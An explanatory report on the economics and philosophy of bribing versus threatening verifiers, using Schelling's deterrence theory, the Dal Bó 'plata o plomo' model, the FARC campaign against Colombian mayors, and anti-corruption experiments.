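# Why threats against verifiers are harder to deter than bribes

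## What does it mean to bribe or threaten a verifier?

A verifier is a person, body or system that checks another party and reports on it. Auditors do this for company accounts, inspectors for factories, judges for criminal defendants, and evaluation teams for AI models. Other people act on the report, so the party being checked has a reason to influence the verifier. That party can bribe the verifier by promising a reward for a favourable report, or threaten it with harm for an unfavourable one. Threats appear to be harder to deter than bribes, partly because someone who makes a successful threat never has to carry it out.

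A verifier writes a report on an audited party for a principal, who relies on the report and can act on it. Suppose a chemical plant, the audited party, may be dumping solvent into a river. The environmental agency, as principal, cannot watch every plant, so it employs an inspector as verifier. The plant either dumps or does not, the inspector visits and files a report, and the agency reads it and either intervenes, with a fine or an investigation, or leaves the plant alone. Now suppose the inspector finds solvent, and the plant's manager phones her after the visit but before she files. The agency will see only her report, not the river, so if he can get her to leave out the solvent, the agency will leave the plant alone.

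Company audits have the same three parties, but the audited company pays the auditor while investors rely on the result. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a 1984 opinion in which US Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the auditor has "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". The reverse case, in which an inspector demands money for not inventing a violation, is a separate problem that this report does not cover.

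Bentham compared bribes and threats in his 1817 plan for reforming Parliament, in a section called "Bribery and Terrorism Compared" (*Works of Jeremy Bentham*). By "terrorism" he meant influence that works through pain. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella report in *Plata o Plomo?* (2006) that he called bribery "pleasurable or alluring" and terrorism "painfully operating" or "coercive". They also observe that later theorists of political influence included only the pleasurable kind in their standard models, where a policymaker resembles an auctioneer and interest groups bid with bribes, campaign contributions and the like.

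"Plata o Plomo?", the title of the paper by Dal Bó and colleagues, means "silver or lead?" Colombian drug cartels often sent this message to judges and other officials during their first week in office. Officials could take the money and leave the cartel alone, or be shot. According to figures from the International Commission of Jurists, 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had received death threats. Dal Bó and colleagues also count lawsuits and smear campaigns as plomo, and one of their cases concerns verifiers in the strict sense. In Argentina in 2002, banks found it easy to take legal action against the officials who regulated them. The new president of the central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity and resigned after Congress rejected the proposal.

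### Bribes, threats and the baseline

A bribe is a benefit that the audited party promises the verifier in return for a favourable report. A threat is a harm that the party says it will inflict if the verifier does not comply, and retaliation is carrying out that threat. Both proposals have the form "if you do this, I will do that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a back-alley robber and a pharmaceutical company might both propose "your money or your life". The difference lies in the baseline, the situation the recipient would have been in without the proposal. A robber who would hurt someone for keeping her wallet is threatening her, because she could normally keep it without being harmed. A travel agent who withholds a holiday from someone who hasn't paid is not threatening him, because he would not normally get a holiday without paying.

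*Coercive Offers* (Stevens 1988) makes the test more exact by considering the values of complying and refusing separately. A bribe raises the value of complying without changing the value of refusing, while a threat lowers the value of refusing without changing the value of complying. A proposal can be a bribe or a threat even if it fails. In Stevens's example, a handful of beans for a cow is a poor offer but still an offer, and a five-dollar bribe is likewise still a bribe. Philosophers call a proposal that both raises the value of complying and lowers the value of refusing a "throffer", and "plata o plomo" is a clear case.

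What this does to the verifier is easiest to see with numbers, using the model of Dal Bó and colleagues. Say that the inspector's job is worth 100 to her when nobody interferes, and that signing a false clean report would cost her 30, through her conscience and the chance of getting caught. In the model's notation her wage is *w*, the bribe is *b*, the harm in the threat is *p* and the cost of the corrupt act is *c*. She gives in when

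*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*,

which comes down to *b* + *p* ≥ *c*. The manager needs silver and lead that together reach 30, and he has no reason to go beyond it.

| The manager's proposal | Her payoff if she signs the clean report | Her payoff if she reports the solvent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 100 |
| Bribe of 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Threat of 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Bribe of 10 with threat of 20 | 80 | 80 |

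With a bribe alone, the verifier's best outcome is the larger of *w* and *w* + *b* − *c*, which is never below *w* because she can decline. With a credible threat alone, her best outcome is the larger of *w* − *c* and *w* − *p*, because she bears the cost of the false report if she obeys and the retaliation if she refuses. Whenever both costs are above zero, she is worse off than if nobody had approached her. Dal Bó and colleagues use the same point to explain why politicians complain about smear campaigns. If interest groups only offered bribes, which politicians can decline, nobody would believe such complaints.

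The claim about bribes is slightly oversimplified. The table's figure is exactly 100 only because we assume that the manager holds all the bargaining power; an inspector who could negotiate would be better off. On the other hand, an honest inspector may attract suspicion merely because people know that the plant approached her. Neither point changes the contrast with threats much, since a threatened inspector can attract suspicion too.

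### The audit client that hints at leaving

The inspector's baseline is simple because the agency pays her wage and the plant has no say in it. If she is "left alone", she gets her wage and no telephone call. An auditor's baseline is less clear because the client whose accounts she reviews also pays her. Suppose an audit partner wants a client to write down the value of its stock, and the finance director remarks that the board has been thinking about its choice of auditor lately. He may have threatened her, or he may only have reminded her of a reward, next year's fee, which he had not yet decided to give.

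Hints of this kind are common. The International Federation of Accountants' guide *Exploring the IESBA Code* warns that pressure is not always explicit. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes an experiment with experienced auditors that shows how small the difference in wording between a hint and an explicit threat can be. In one version, client managers asked the auditor to consider merger talks when weighing proposed corrections. In the other, they asked the auditor outright to waive further corrections, and tied the auditor's continued engagement to the success of the talks. An auditor who can guess the condition in the first version faces much the same choice as one who is told it.

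One way to tell whether the hint is a threat or a bribe is to ask what would have happened anyway. If the client has renewed the contract every year for a decade, dismissal is a loss, and the hint is a threat. If the client puts the work out to tender every year and the incumbent usually loses, the partner had little reason to expect next year's fee, and the hint is closer to a bribe. Another way is to ask what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, contrasts an employer who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" with one who threatens to fire an employee for refusing sex. The sanction is the same, but on moralised accounts of coercion only the second threat is coercive. A client may properly change auditors to get a lower fee, but some of the theorists Kiener surveys would call it illegitimate to threaten an auditor with dismissal for an honest opinion, even where the client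 was free to leave, as they do with blackmail.

The answer also depends largely on whether the partner can replace the income. Stevens borrows a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a dealer who normally sells drugs for $20 will today give them away, but only to a customer who beats somebody up. If the customer can buy elsewhere at the usual price, refusing leaves him no worse off, so the proposal is an offer. If he depends on this dealer, refusing leaves him worse off, so it is a throffer. Stevens partly retreats from this conclusion, conceding that the dealer may simply have raised his price, as Harry Frankfurt's rival account implies, so the philosophy does not settle the case.

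The accounting research at least shows who would be hurt by losing a client. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the clients of the largest US accounting firms in 1996. Measured by the clients' own sales, no client made up more than 0.2% of any firm's total, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's total. Losing a large client could mean fewer staff and lower partner pay in that office. A client's hint that it might leave may therefore be a serious threat to the partner who signs the report, even if it matters little to the firm as a whole.

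Reynolds and Francis found no sign that such dependence biased auditors' reports. Among 2,439 companies in potential financial distress, an audit office's larger clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" report, the auditor's warning that a company may not survive the year. They attribute this to the greater damage that a botched audit of a large client does to an auditor's reputation. This is decent evidence that auditors were not especially lenient towards big clients at that time. But Reynolds and Francis assume that auditors report objectively on small clients, so they would miss leniency towards all clients, and their data don't show which clients had hinted at leaving.

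In its code, the international ethics board for accountants (IESBA, 2025) accepts that one circumstance can create both a "self-interest threat" and an "intimidation threat", where "threat" means any danger to sound conduct. A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgement, and an intimidation threat arises when actual or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively. A code of ethics can let the two overlap because it has to guard against both. The label matters for the study of deterrence, however, because it settles whether the hint by itself has made the auditor worse off.

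The most workable baseline is what the verifier would have had if the audited party had never tried to influence reports. By that measure, the finance director has threatened a partner who could expect renewal and cannot easily replace the fee, but has offered a bribe to one who was about to lose the client anyway. Another of Nozick's cases shows why the baseline must exclude earlier attempts at influence. A slave owner beats his slave every morning and one day offers to skip the beating in exchange for a service. This is plainly a threat, but it would count as a generous offer if the baseline were the usual course of events. Similarly, a plant that harasses every inspector and offers to stop in return for a clean report is making a threat, however long the harassment has gone on.

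### Credibility, commitment and equilibrium

A bribe or threat is credible when the verifier has reason to believe that the audited party will carry it out. Bribes can fail this test as easily as threats. If the manager promises to pay the inspector next month, he has every reason to keep the money once she files a clean report, and she cannot sue him for it. If he threatens to burn her car, burning it after the agency has fined the plant recovers nothing and may put him in prison. Dal Bó and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the official believes both the promise and the threat.

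A threat gets its force from the probability of punishment after defiance minus the probability of punishment after compliance, as Myerson (2018) explains for relations between states in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*. An inspector who expects an attack with probability 60% if she reports the solvent, and 50% if she keeps quiet, gains very little safety by staying silent. The manager has to convince her that he will hurt her if she reports and, less obviously, that he will leave her alone if she does not.

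A commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later freedom to choose otherwise. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, adds that it helps only if the other side can see it and nobody can undo it. His example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Two sides each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. Slantchev considers it reasonable to predict that each side will escalate with probability one in five and lose 0.2 on average. But if one army burns its bridge first, it can no longer back down. The opponent must then choose between losing 5 by escalating and losing 1 by backing down, so it backs down and the army gains 1. Myerson credits this line of thought to the economist Thomas Schelling.

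An outcome is "in equilibrium" when each side is responding as well as it can to the other. In the same game, once the bridge is gone, one army advances and the other yields, and neither could do better by changing its own move. The prospect of a war in which each would lose 5 sustains this outcome, though the war is never fought. Likewise, if an inspector expects retaliation, she signs the clean report and the manager leaves her car alone, so there would be no attacks on inspectors to count.

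### Deterring an offer and resisting one

Deterring a bribe or threat means getting the audited party to decide against proposing it, while resisting one means reporting honestly after the proposal has arrived. Much of the deterrence against bribes comes from the verifier's resistance. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, an interest group that can only bribe stays out when the favour is worth less than the bribe would cost. If a clean report is worth 25 to the plant and the inspector's price is 30, the manager does not call. If he misjudges her and calls anyway, she declines and is back at 100.

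If a threatened inspector refuses and reports the solvent, the agency gets its evidence, but she is left with 100 − *p* instead of 100 if the manager carries out his threat. An agency can solve the problem of bribery by hiring only inspectors who are always honest. When those inspectors are threatened, the agency gets accurate reports for as long as they are willing to accept the punishment, and it still needs a way to convince the manager that threatening them is pointless.

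## Why does a successful threat cost the threatener almost nothing?

The manager of the chemical plant has to pay a bribe if the inspector gives in, but he has to carry out a threat only if she defies him. Suppose he offers her 300 to leave the solvent out of her report when 30 would have been enough. She files the clean report and he has wasted 270. If he instead threatens her with a harm of 300 when 30 would have been enough, she files the same report and he doesn't carry out the threat, so he loses nothing by having made it larger than necessary.

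Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished two kinds of threat. Some tell the other side what the threatener would do anyway, as when a firm warns that it will match a rival's price cut. Others announce an act that the threatener would rather not perform, such as a costly strike over a few cents an hour. A union that makes such a threat wants the raise without the strike, and "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". The union therefore has a reason to bind itself to strike if management refuses. The more certain management is that the union would strike, the less likely the union is to have to.

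Schelling concluded that a deterrent threat cannot be too large in itself, because nobody has to carry out a threat large enough to succeed. Prison is a harsher penalty than a city needs to deter overtime parking, but the city would spend nothing on imprisonment if every driver believed the threat and moved his car. Size becomes a problem when it makes the threat hard to believe. An inspector may believe a manager who says he will have her sued, and ignore one who says he will blow up her office. The threatened act may even hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to ram someone's old car with his own new one, and Slantchev makes the same point in his lecture notes, *Credible Commitments*.

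A promise has to be kept after it has worked. Once the inspector has filed, the manager has what he wanted but still owes her the money. Schelling observes that people often fail to find a way to make such promises binding, even when both sides would gain. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to hold the prisoner to that promise. If the manager does keep his promises, he must pay every inspector who accepts, so bribing a hundred at 30 each costs him 3,000. If he threatens a hundred instead and 98 give in, he has only two threats to carry out.

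### The risk that a threat fails

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observed that a promise is costly when it succeeds, while a threat is costly when it fails. The threatener has a reason to hold back because the threat may fail. The inspector may have filed her report before the manager called, or she may care less about her car than he supposed. Schelling thought that the greatest cost of many threats was the risk of having to carry them out.

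He worked this out in a small game. The threatener gains 1 if the target gives in, gets nothing if he leaves defiance unpunished, and loses *Y* if he punishes it. The target gets 0 for giving in, gets 1 for defying without being punished, and loses *X* if punished. With probability *P* the threat fails for some reason unrelated to its size. The threatener can commit to punishing defiance with any probability *q* he chooses. Defiance is then worth (1 − *q*) − *qX* to the target, so the threat works only if *q* is above 1/(1 + *X*). The threatener's expected payoff is 1 − *P* − *PqY*, which falls as *q* rises, so he should choose the smallest *q* that works.

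Suppose *X* is 3, *Y* is 10 and *P* is 0.1. A threat of certain punishment gives the threatener 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so he would do better to make no threat. A threat to punish with a probability just above one in four deters the target just as well and gives the threatener about 0.65. Schelling notes that threatening a quarter of the punishment with certainty would be equivalent in this game. A threat can therefore be too large if the threatener might have to carry it out.

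### A model with both silver and lead

The "plata o plomo" model of Dal Bó and colleagues has the same risk of failure, and it lets the threatener offer money as well. In the model, a pressure group wants a favour from an official. The official, here the inspector, gives in if *b* ≥ *c* − *p*, where *b* is the bribe, *p* is the threatened harm and *c* is her cost of doing the corrupt thing. The favour is worth π to the group. For the chemical plant, π is the fine that a clean report avoids.

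The group does not know whether the official can comply. With probability γ he can accept or reject the deal. With probability 1 − γ he cannot accept, perhaps because a superior or a journalist is watching him. Dal Bó and colleagues also read 1 − γ as the share of officials who are incorruptible. An official who cannot accept suffers the punishment, even if he wanted to accept.

Delivering a bribe costs the group β*f*(*b*), and delivering a punishment costs it ρ*g*(*p*). The functions *f* and *g* describe how cost grows with size. Both start at zero and climb more and more steeply. The multipliers β and ρ describe the surroundings: β is high where financial monitoring is strict, and ρ is high where thugs are expensive to hire or courts are hard to manipulate. The group's expected profit is

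γ[π − β*f*(*b*)] − (1 − γ)ρ*g*(*p*).

When the official can comply, the group gets the favour and pays the bribe; otherwise it gets nothing and pays for the punishment. The group's payoff includes no cost for a threat that the official obeys.

The group has no reason to offer more than the minimum, so it sets *b* = *c* − *p* and only has to choose *p*. A slightly harsher threat saves it some bribe money in a share γ of cases and makes the punishment dearer in the other 1 − γ. The best threat balances the two:

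γβ*f*′(*c* − *p*) = (1 − γ)ρ*g*′(*p*),

where *f*′ and *g*′ are the costs of a little more bribe and a little more punishment. Since the first small amount of either costs next to nothing, a group that acts at all will use both. It acts if the favour is worth at least

β*f*(*c* − *p*) + [(1 − γ)/γ]ρ*g*(*p*),

with *p* at its best value. A group that can only bribe needs a favour worth β*f*(*c*), which is always more.

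The model assumes the threat is credible, so the formula leaves out whatever the group had to spend to be believed. In his 1956 essay, Schelling wrote that after a refusal the threat no longer deters, the earlier commitment is the only reason to carry it out, and both sides would like to find a way to undo that commitment.

### A worked example

Dal Bó and colleagues leave *f* and *g* general, so the numbers that follow illustrate their model and do not come from their paper. Let a bribe cost *b*²/2 and a punishment *p*²/2, and let β, ρ and *c* all equal 1. The balancing condition becomes γ(1 − *p*) = (1 − γ)*p*, which gives *p* = γ and *b* = 1 − γ. The smallest favour worth pursuing is then

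(1 − γ)²/2 + [(1 − γ)/γ](γ²/2) = (1 − γ)/2.

With bribes alone, the group must offer the full 1, and the smallest favour worth pursuing is 1/2.

| Chance γ that the official can comply | Best bribe and threat together | Smallest favour worth pursuing: bribe only | Threat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.05 |
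| 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

When nine officials in ten can comply, being able to threaten as well as bribe lowers the value of the smallest favour worth pursuing from 0.5 to 0.05. If the values of favours were spread evenly between 0 and 1, groups that could do both would pursue 95% of them, up from half with bribes alone.

Even here, the threat costs the group something. At γ = 0.9 the group expects to spend 0.045 per official, and nine-tenths of that (0.0405) goes on punishing people who could not have complied. The total is small because threats rarely fail. With bribes alone, the group would expect to spend 0.45.

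The top row of the table shows the opposite case, in which only one official in ten can comply. A group that relies on threats alone must then keep carrying them out, and it needs a favour worth 4.5 to break even, nine times what a briber needs. When every official can comply, the cost of punishment drops out of the formula however large ρ is. The group can then threaten something ruinously expensive and pay nothing, as in Schelling's parking example. So whether threats are cheap depends as much on a high γ as on the targets believing them, and a threatener who overestimates how many of his targets are free to obey him can lose a great deal.

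### What a small bribe may mean

Bribes are smaller when threats accompany them, because the group offers only *c* − *p*. Dal Bó and colleagues connect this with the economist Gordon Tullock's 1997 puzzle about why special interests seem to spend so little on lobbying compared with what they can get out of politics. They suggest that coercion explains part of the gap.

In the worked example, the group pays a bribe of 0.1 for a favour worth 5. An investigator who finds the payment can infer only the difference between *c* and *p* from its size. It could be that *c* was 0.1 and nobody threatened the official, or that *c* was 1 and the group threatened a harm of 0.9. The investigator could therefore easily mistake a threatened official for one with few scruples and a low price.

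Part of *c* can be estimated, though, because it includes the official's chance of getting caught and the penalty he would face. If a judge has risked ten years in prison for a week's pay, something besides the money probably moved him. He may have been threatened, but he may also have expected further favours later or felt sure that nobody would find out. A suspiciously small bribe is therefore a reason to ask about threats, but it is far from proof of one.

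The explanation seems to fit Colombian judges better than the American politics Tullock had in mind. American interest groups would have to rely mostly on smear campaigns and lawsuits, and their contributions may be small simply because they buy little. Dal Bó and colleagues say only that threats may explain the puzzle "at least in part".

At γ = 0.9, a group that drops the bribe and relies only on the threat needs a favour worth 0.056 instead of 0.05. The difference is small, and investigators would find no bribe in the official's bank account.

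### The Colombian mayors

Dal Bó and colleagues describe a mass threat in Colombia. In June 2002 the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist guerrilla group, began a campaign demanding that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign or face kidnapping or assassination. Two months later, 222 of them had resigned and two mayors were dead. León Valencia, a political analyst and former guerrilla, called the campaign "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic".

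The Christian Science Monitor's *Rebels' brazen bid to paralyze Colombia* described how the threat reached Hobo, a village of 6,000 people. A local FARC commander telephoned the mayor, James Lozada, and gave him 72 hours to step down. "With one phone call they paralyzed everything," said Betty Sanchez, who ran the old people's home. The town hall closed, and with no mayor to sign contracts and release money, the school canteen shut and the health centre began to run out of drugs.

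Lozada had good reason to take the call seriously. Amnesty International's *Colombia* (2002), a press release of 7 June, condemned the killing of the mayor of Solita the day before, allegedly by the FARC, and the group's ultimatum to mayors and councillors in the surrounding department of Caquetá. One killing can frighten every mayor who hears of it, whereas each mayor has to be bribed separately. Schelling made the related point in 1956 that someone who can divide a threat into a series of smaller ones can carry out the first few as a lesson, which makes the rest easier to believe.

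The figures show that a threat can make hundreds of officials resign even if the people making it carry out very little of it. The ratio of 111 resignations to each killing is less solid. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Colombia's armed groups had already been killing about one mayor a month for three years, so one would have expected two deaths in two months without any ultimatum. Perhaps the FARC got its resignations without any additional killings, which would mean the threat took even less violence than the ratio suggests. But the mayors were also afraid because of some three dozen earlier deaths, and a group without that history might have had to kill many more people before anyone resigned.

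Later counts give a lower but still very lopsided ratio. The U.S. State Department's *Colombia* (2003) says that guerrillas killed nine mayors in 2002 and forced nearly 400 to submit their resignations. The INS Resource Information Center's *Colombia* (2003), a research note by the American immigration service, cites the Colombian Federation of Municipalities' count of 13 mayors killed in the first eleven months of that year, most of them apparently by the FARC. These figures give between 30 and 45 resignations for each death.

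The model is a worse fit for the mayors who stayed in office. It assumes that the group punishes every refusal, but two months into the campaign, 241 of the 463 mayors had not resigned, and the FARC had plainly not killed or kidnapped them all. German Calderon, the mayor of Pitalito, let his deadline pass and went about with five army bodyguards. The mayors faced something closer to Schelling's threat of a *chance* of punishment, with a harm so great that a small chance was enough to make about half of them resign.

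A threatener may refrain from violence because his targets obeyed, or because those bodyguards keep him from reaching them. In The Christian Science Monitor's *For Colombia's mayors, it's a year of living dangerously* (July 2003), Gilberto Toro, the head of the Federation of Municipalities, argued that fewer mayors were dying than before the ultimatum because the state now gave them guards, armoured vests and cars. The article counts 13 mayors killed since June 2002, again about one a month, so it's doubtful that deaths fell. But protection may well have prevented a rise, in which case the low number of deaths is partly due to the government.

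It is also unclear which mayors obeyed. The governor of Huila, the department that includes Hobo, refused to accept resignations made under duress, so Lozada remained mayor in name, did no work, and hoped that the gesture would save him. By December more than 300 mayors had fled their towns, according to the INS Resource Information Center, and many of them ran their offices from police and military buildings in the regional capitals, neither resigning nor fully defying the order.

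Dal Bó and colleagues chose the campaign as an illustration and do not compare it with failed threats, which newspapers are less likely to cover. The mayors were also not verifiers, and the FARC wanted them gone rather than wanting false reports from them. The case is good evidence that the asymmetry can operate on a large scale, but it provides little evidence of how often it does.

### Consent and traces

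A bribe, unlike a threat, needs the verifier's consent, and once she has taken the money she is party to an offence. The payment also leaves evidence, because money has to leave the plant and reach the inspector, and even a job for her brother puts his name on a payroll. This is why β in the model depends on financial monitoring. Dal Bó and colleagues give lax accounting standards and unreliable auditors as reasons why bribes might become cheaper. A threat that works does not have to be carried out, so the inspector's car is still in her drive and her bank balance is unchanged. The manager does have to reach her, since, as Schelling remarks, a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he cannot find at home. But the message may be one telephone call, or a remark with an innocent reading, like the finance director's about the choice of auditor.

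Failed threats lead to attacks that can be counted, but a fall in the count can mean that threats have become more effective. In the worked example with γ = 0.9, one approach in ten ends in punishment, and nine officials give in for every one who is hurt. If γ rises to 0.99, only one approach in a hundred ends in an attack, and almost everyone gives in. A police force that saw attacks on inspectors fall by nine-tenths might wrongly conclude that the industry had become safer.

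A threat may, however, be easier to discover than a bribe if the target feels safe enough to talk. A bribed inspector and the manager who paid her both want to keep quiet, whereas a threatened inspector would often like someone to know. She can record the call or go to the agency. Lozada and Calderon both spoke openly to a foreign newspaper while the FARC's ultimatum was in force, which few officials on a cartel's payroll would do. But the manager can also threaten to hurt the inspector if she reports his call. If she believes both threats, the agency receives a clean report and no complaint, and it has no payment to trace.

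## Why do better pay and heavier penalties work less well against threats?

Suppose the environmental agency suspects that plants are bribing its inspectors, and offers inspectors a reward of 50 for each violation they report and a laboratory confirms. Signing a false clean report used to cost an inspector 30. Now it also costs her the reward, so the manager's bribe and threat must together reach 80. In the notation of Dal Bó and colleagues, a reward *R* changes the condition for giving in from *b* + *p* ≥ *c* to *b* + *p* ≥ *c* + *R*.

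If a clean report saves the plant 60, the reward stops bribery, because the manager would have to pay a bribe of 80 to save 60. But he can still threaten her with a harm of 80 instead of 30, without spending any more if she gives in.

| Reward for an honest report | Smallest bribe or threat that works | Plant's gain if it bribes | Plant's gain if a threat succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
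| 50 | 80 | −20 | 60 |
| 500 | 530 | −470 | 60 |

Rewards do hurt a threatener whose threats sometimes fail, because he has to make bigger threats and carry them out when they fail. In the earlier worked example, nine officials in ten can comply. If a reward doubles the pressure needed from 1 to 2, the smallest favour worth pursuing rises fourfold for both kinds of group, from 0.5 to 2 for one that can only bribe and from 0.056 to 0.22 for one that can only threaten. But if the values of favours are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward stops all of the bribers, while 78% of the threateners carry on.

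An ordinary pay rise, which the inspector gets whatever she reports, has even less effect, because her wage appears on both sides of the original condition and cancels out. Her wage affects her choice only if she might lose the job for lying. If the agency catches and dismisses one dishonest inspector in five, a rise of 100 adds 20 to the expected cost of a false report, and the manager can offset that by adding 20 to his threat.

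### The hospitals of Buenos Aires

There is some evidence that pay works against bribery when managers face some scrutiny. In 1996 the city government of Buenos Aires, worried about corrupt purchasing in its 33 hospitals, began to collect the prices each paid for needles, syringes, X-ray film and other basic supplies (Savedoff 2008, *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption*). Some hospitals were paying ten times as much as others for ethyl alcohol. Prices fell in September, before the city sent purchasing managers the first comparisons in October, so the managers were probably reacting to being watched rather than to learning what other hospitals paid.

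In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose to 10% below their starting level. Higher wages made no difference in the first phase, when managers could expect the closest scrutiny. In the last phase, when scrutiny was moderate, a 10% higher wage was associated with prices more than 2% lower. This fits the standard theory, in which a good salary deters bribery only if there is a chance of losing it, and adds little when scrutiny alone keeps people honest. Savedoff attributes the later rise in prices to managers noticing that the city took no action against those who overpaid.

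The wage result is less certain than the fall in prices. An earlier analysis of the same hospitals (Mera, Weinschelbaum and Schargrodsky 2000, in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina*) found no evidence that higher wages led to lower prices.

We can't learn much about threats from either result. A manager who overpaid because a supplier had frightened him would look the same in the price data as one who overpaid for a kickback. Monitoring might have given him an excuse to refuse, or it might have left him unable to obey. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, closer monitoring lowers γ, the chance that an official can comply. Fewer groups then find it worth acting, but those that do will punish a larger share of the officials they approach.

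### When bribes become dearer

The agency could instead punish inspectors who take money. If the expected penalty is 40, the manager's bribe has to rise from 30 to 70, but a threat of 30 still works, because an inspector who signs out of fear has taken no money and avoids the penalty. If the agency punishes false reports whatever the motive, the threat also has to rise to 70, but the agency then has to punish inspectors for giving in to threats it failed to protect them from.

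Dal Bó and colleagues show that when bribes become more expensive to deliver, groups that remain active pay smaller bribes and make harsher threats. Fewer groups find it worth acting, so corruption still falls. In the worked example, suppose that half of officials are able to comply and that stricter financial monitoring makes any given bribe four times as expensive. The best bribe for a group falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the best threat rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The share of groups that act drops from 75% to 60%, but the average official's loss rises from 0.375 to 0.48.

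Lessing (2014), in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, studies a similar choice between money and force. In his model, a drug cartel decides how heavily to arm and then learns its profits. A police officer, who cannot see the profits, demands a bribe. The cartel can pay, hide or fight. When the government cracks down, officers can take more from a cartel that refuses to pay, so corrupt officers can demand larger bribes. In Rio de Janeiro, the kingpin of the biggest favela, or slum, reported paying half of his revenue in bribes. Weapons reduce what the cartel loses in a raid and frighten the officer into accepting a smaller bribe.

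In Lessing's simulation of light enforcement, the officer demands 4.7 from an unarmed cartel. Arming would reduce this to 1.9, but the weapons cost more than they save. After a crackdown, a raid takes 44% of the profits of a cartel that hides and 28% of those of a cartel that fights. Arming now saves more than it costs, and the cartel fights 30% of the time. Once a cartel is armed, further crackdowns increase fighting if officers fear the cartel more than punishment for taking bribes, and reduce it if they fear the punishment more. Heavier penalties for corrupt officers make fighting more likely, because the officers demand larger bribes to take the risk.

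Lessing proposes making repression conditional, so that it falls much harder on cartels that fight than on those that hide. In his model, making repression conditional enough always stops the fighting. He argues that this explains why two large crackdowns had opposite results. In Mexico, President Felipe Calderón sent in the army in 2006 and insisted on pursuing all cartels "without distinction". Violence between cartels and the state rose about ninefold. In Rio, where the police killed 1,330 civilians in 2007, the state began announcing its occupations of favelas in advance and putting disarming traffickers ahead of arresting them. By 2012 such violence had fallen by 68%.

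A smaller Rio programme is better evidence, because the government introduced it and then reversed it. From 2001, police in a handful of favelas left traffickers alone if they did not carry guns openly, sell near schools or employ children. Homicides fell to zero in the first year. A hard-line commander took over in 2003, police violence rose, and the traffickers went back to fighting.

Colombia fits this explanation less well. Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel killed hundreds of judges, investigators and police, while the rival Cali cartel preferred bribery. Cali's leader, Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, said, "We don't kill judges... we buy them". Both cartels faced the same government, so its policy alone can hardly explain the difference. In Mexico, about 88% of drug-related homicides were among cartels, and a larger drug market may have given them more to fight over. Rio also staffed its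 new police units with fresh recruits trained in human rights. Lessing replies that traffickers stopped fighting too soon for the recruits to have won over residents. That is plausible, but several things changed at once.

The police in Lessing's model also differ from the inspector because they demand the bribes, so the cartel is partly defending itself against extortion. The risk of making bribes more expensive while leaving threats easy to make still applies to the inspector. *What reduces drug-trafficking-related violence?*, on the Journal of Politics blog, goes further and argues that anti-corruption policies, "if anything, increase violence", because bribes give officials a stake in keeping the peace. It also questions whether conditional repression is credible where governments expect to last only a few years.

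Under a conditional policy, the chemical plant would pay a large fine for threatening an inspector on top of the fine for dumping. If the total were no higher than the fine for dumping alone, a manager who had already dumped would risk nothing further by making threats. But this policy is harder to enforce against the plant than against a cartel, because the police can usually tell when a cartel is shooting at them, while the agency may never hear about a threatening telephone call.

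### Leniency and retaliation

Suppose the fine for threatening an inspector is 1,000, and 40% of complaints lead to conviction. If every threatened inspector complains, the manager expects to lose 400 by threatening one. If he also threatens to hurt her for complaining, and only one inspector in twenty then dares to complain, he expects to lose 20. Raising the fine to 2,000 increases his expected loss to 40.

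Both parties to a bribe are guilty, so the agency can promise to spare whichever of them confesses first. The inspector and the manager each then have to worry that the other will confess, which gives both a reason to do it first. When the manager threatens the inspector instead, only he is guilty of the threat. She needs no pardon for having been threatened, so he has no reason to fear that she will confess to save herself. If she has already signed a false report, an amnesty for reports signed under duress removes one reason to keep quiet, and if the manager hired someone to burn her car, that person may testify against him, but neither measure makes her safe from retaliation.

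An experiment in Hyderabad shows how much retaliation can weaken a measure against bribery. In 2011, the economist Kaushik Basu proposed that India stop punishing people who pay "harassment bribes", which officials demand for services that citizens are entitled to anyway. Citizens could then report the official without incriminating themselves. *Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with 360 students playing officials and citizens for real money. An official could demand up to 200 rupees, and the citizen could refuse, pay quietly, or pay and report. Reporting raised the official's chance of conviction from 5% to 40%.

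In a bribery experiment described in Ideas for India's *Should bribe givers be let off*, a column by one of the researchers, citizens chose to report 25% of the time and 38% of officials demanded bribes when the law punished both sides. When citizens had immunity, reporting rose to 59% and demands fell to 24%. In a third version, an official who escaped conviction after a report could spend 50 rupees to make the citizen lose 150. Officials gained no money by doing this, but 44% chose to do it. Demands returned to 38%, and reporting fell to 42%.

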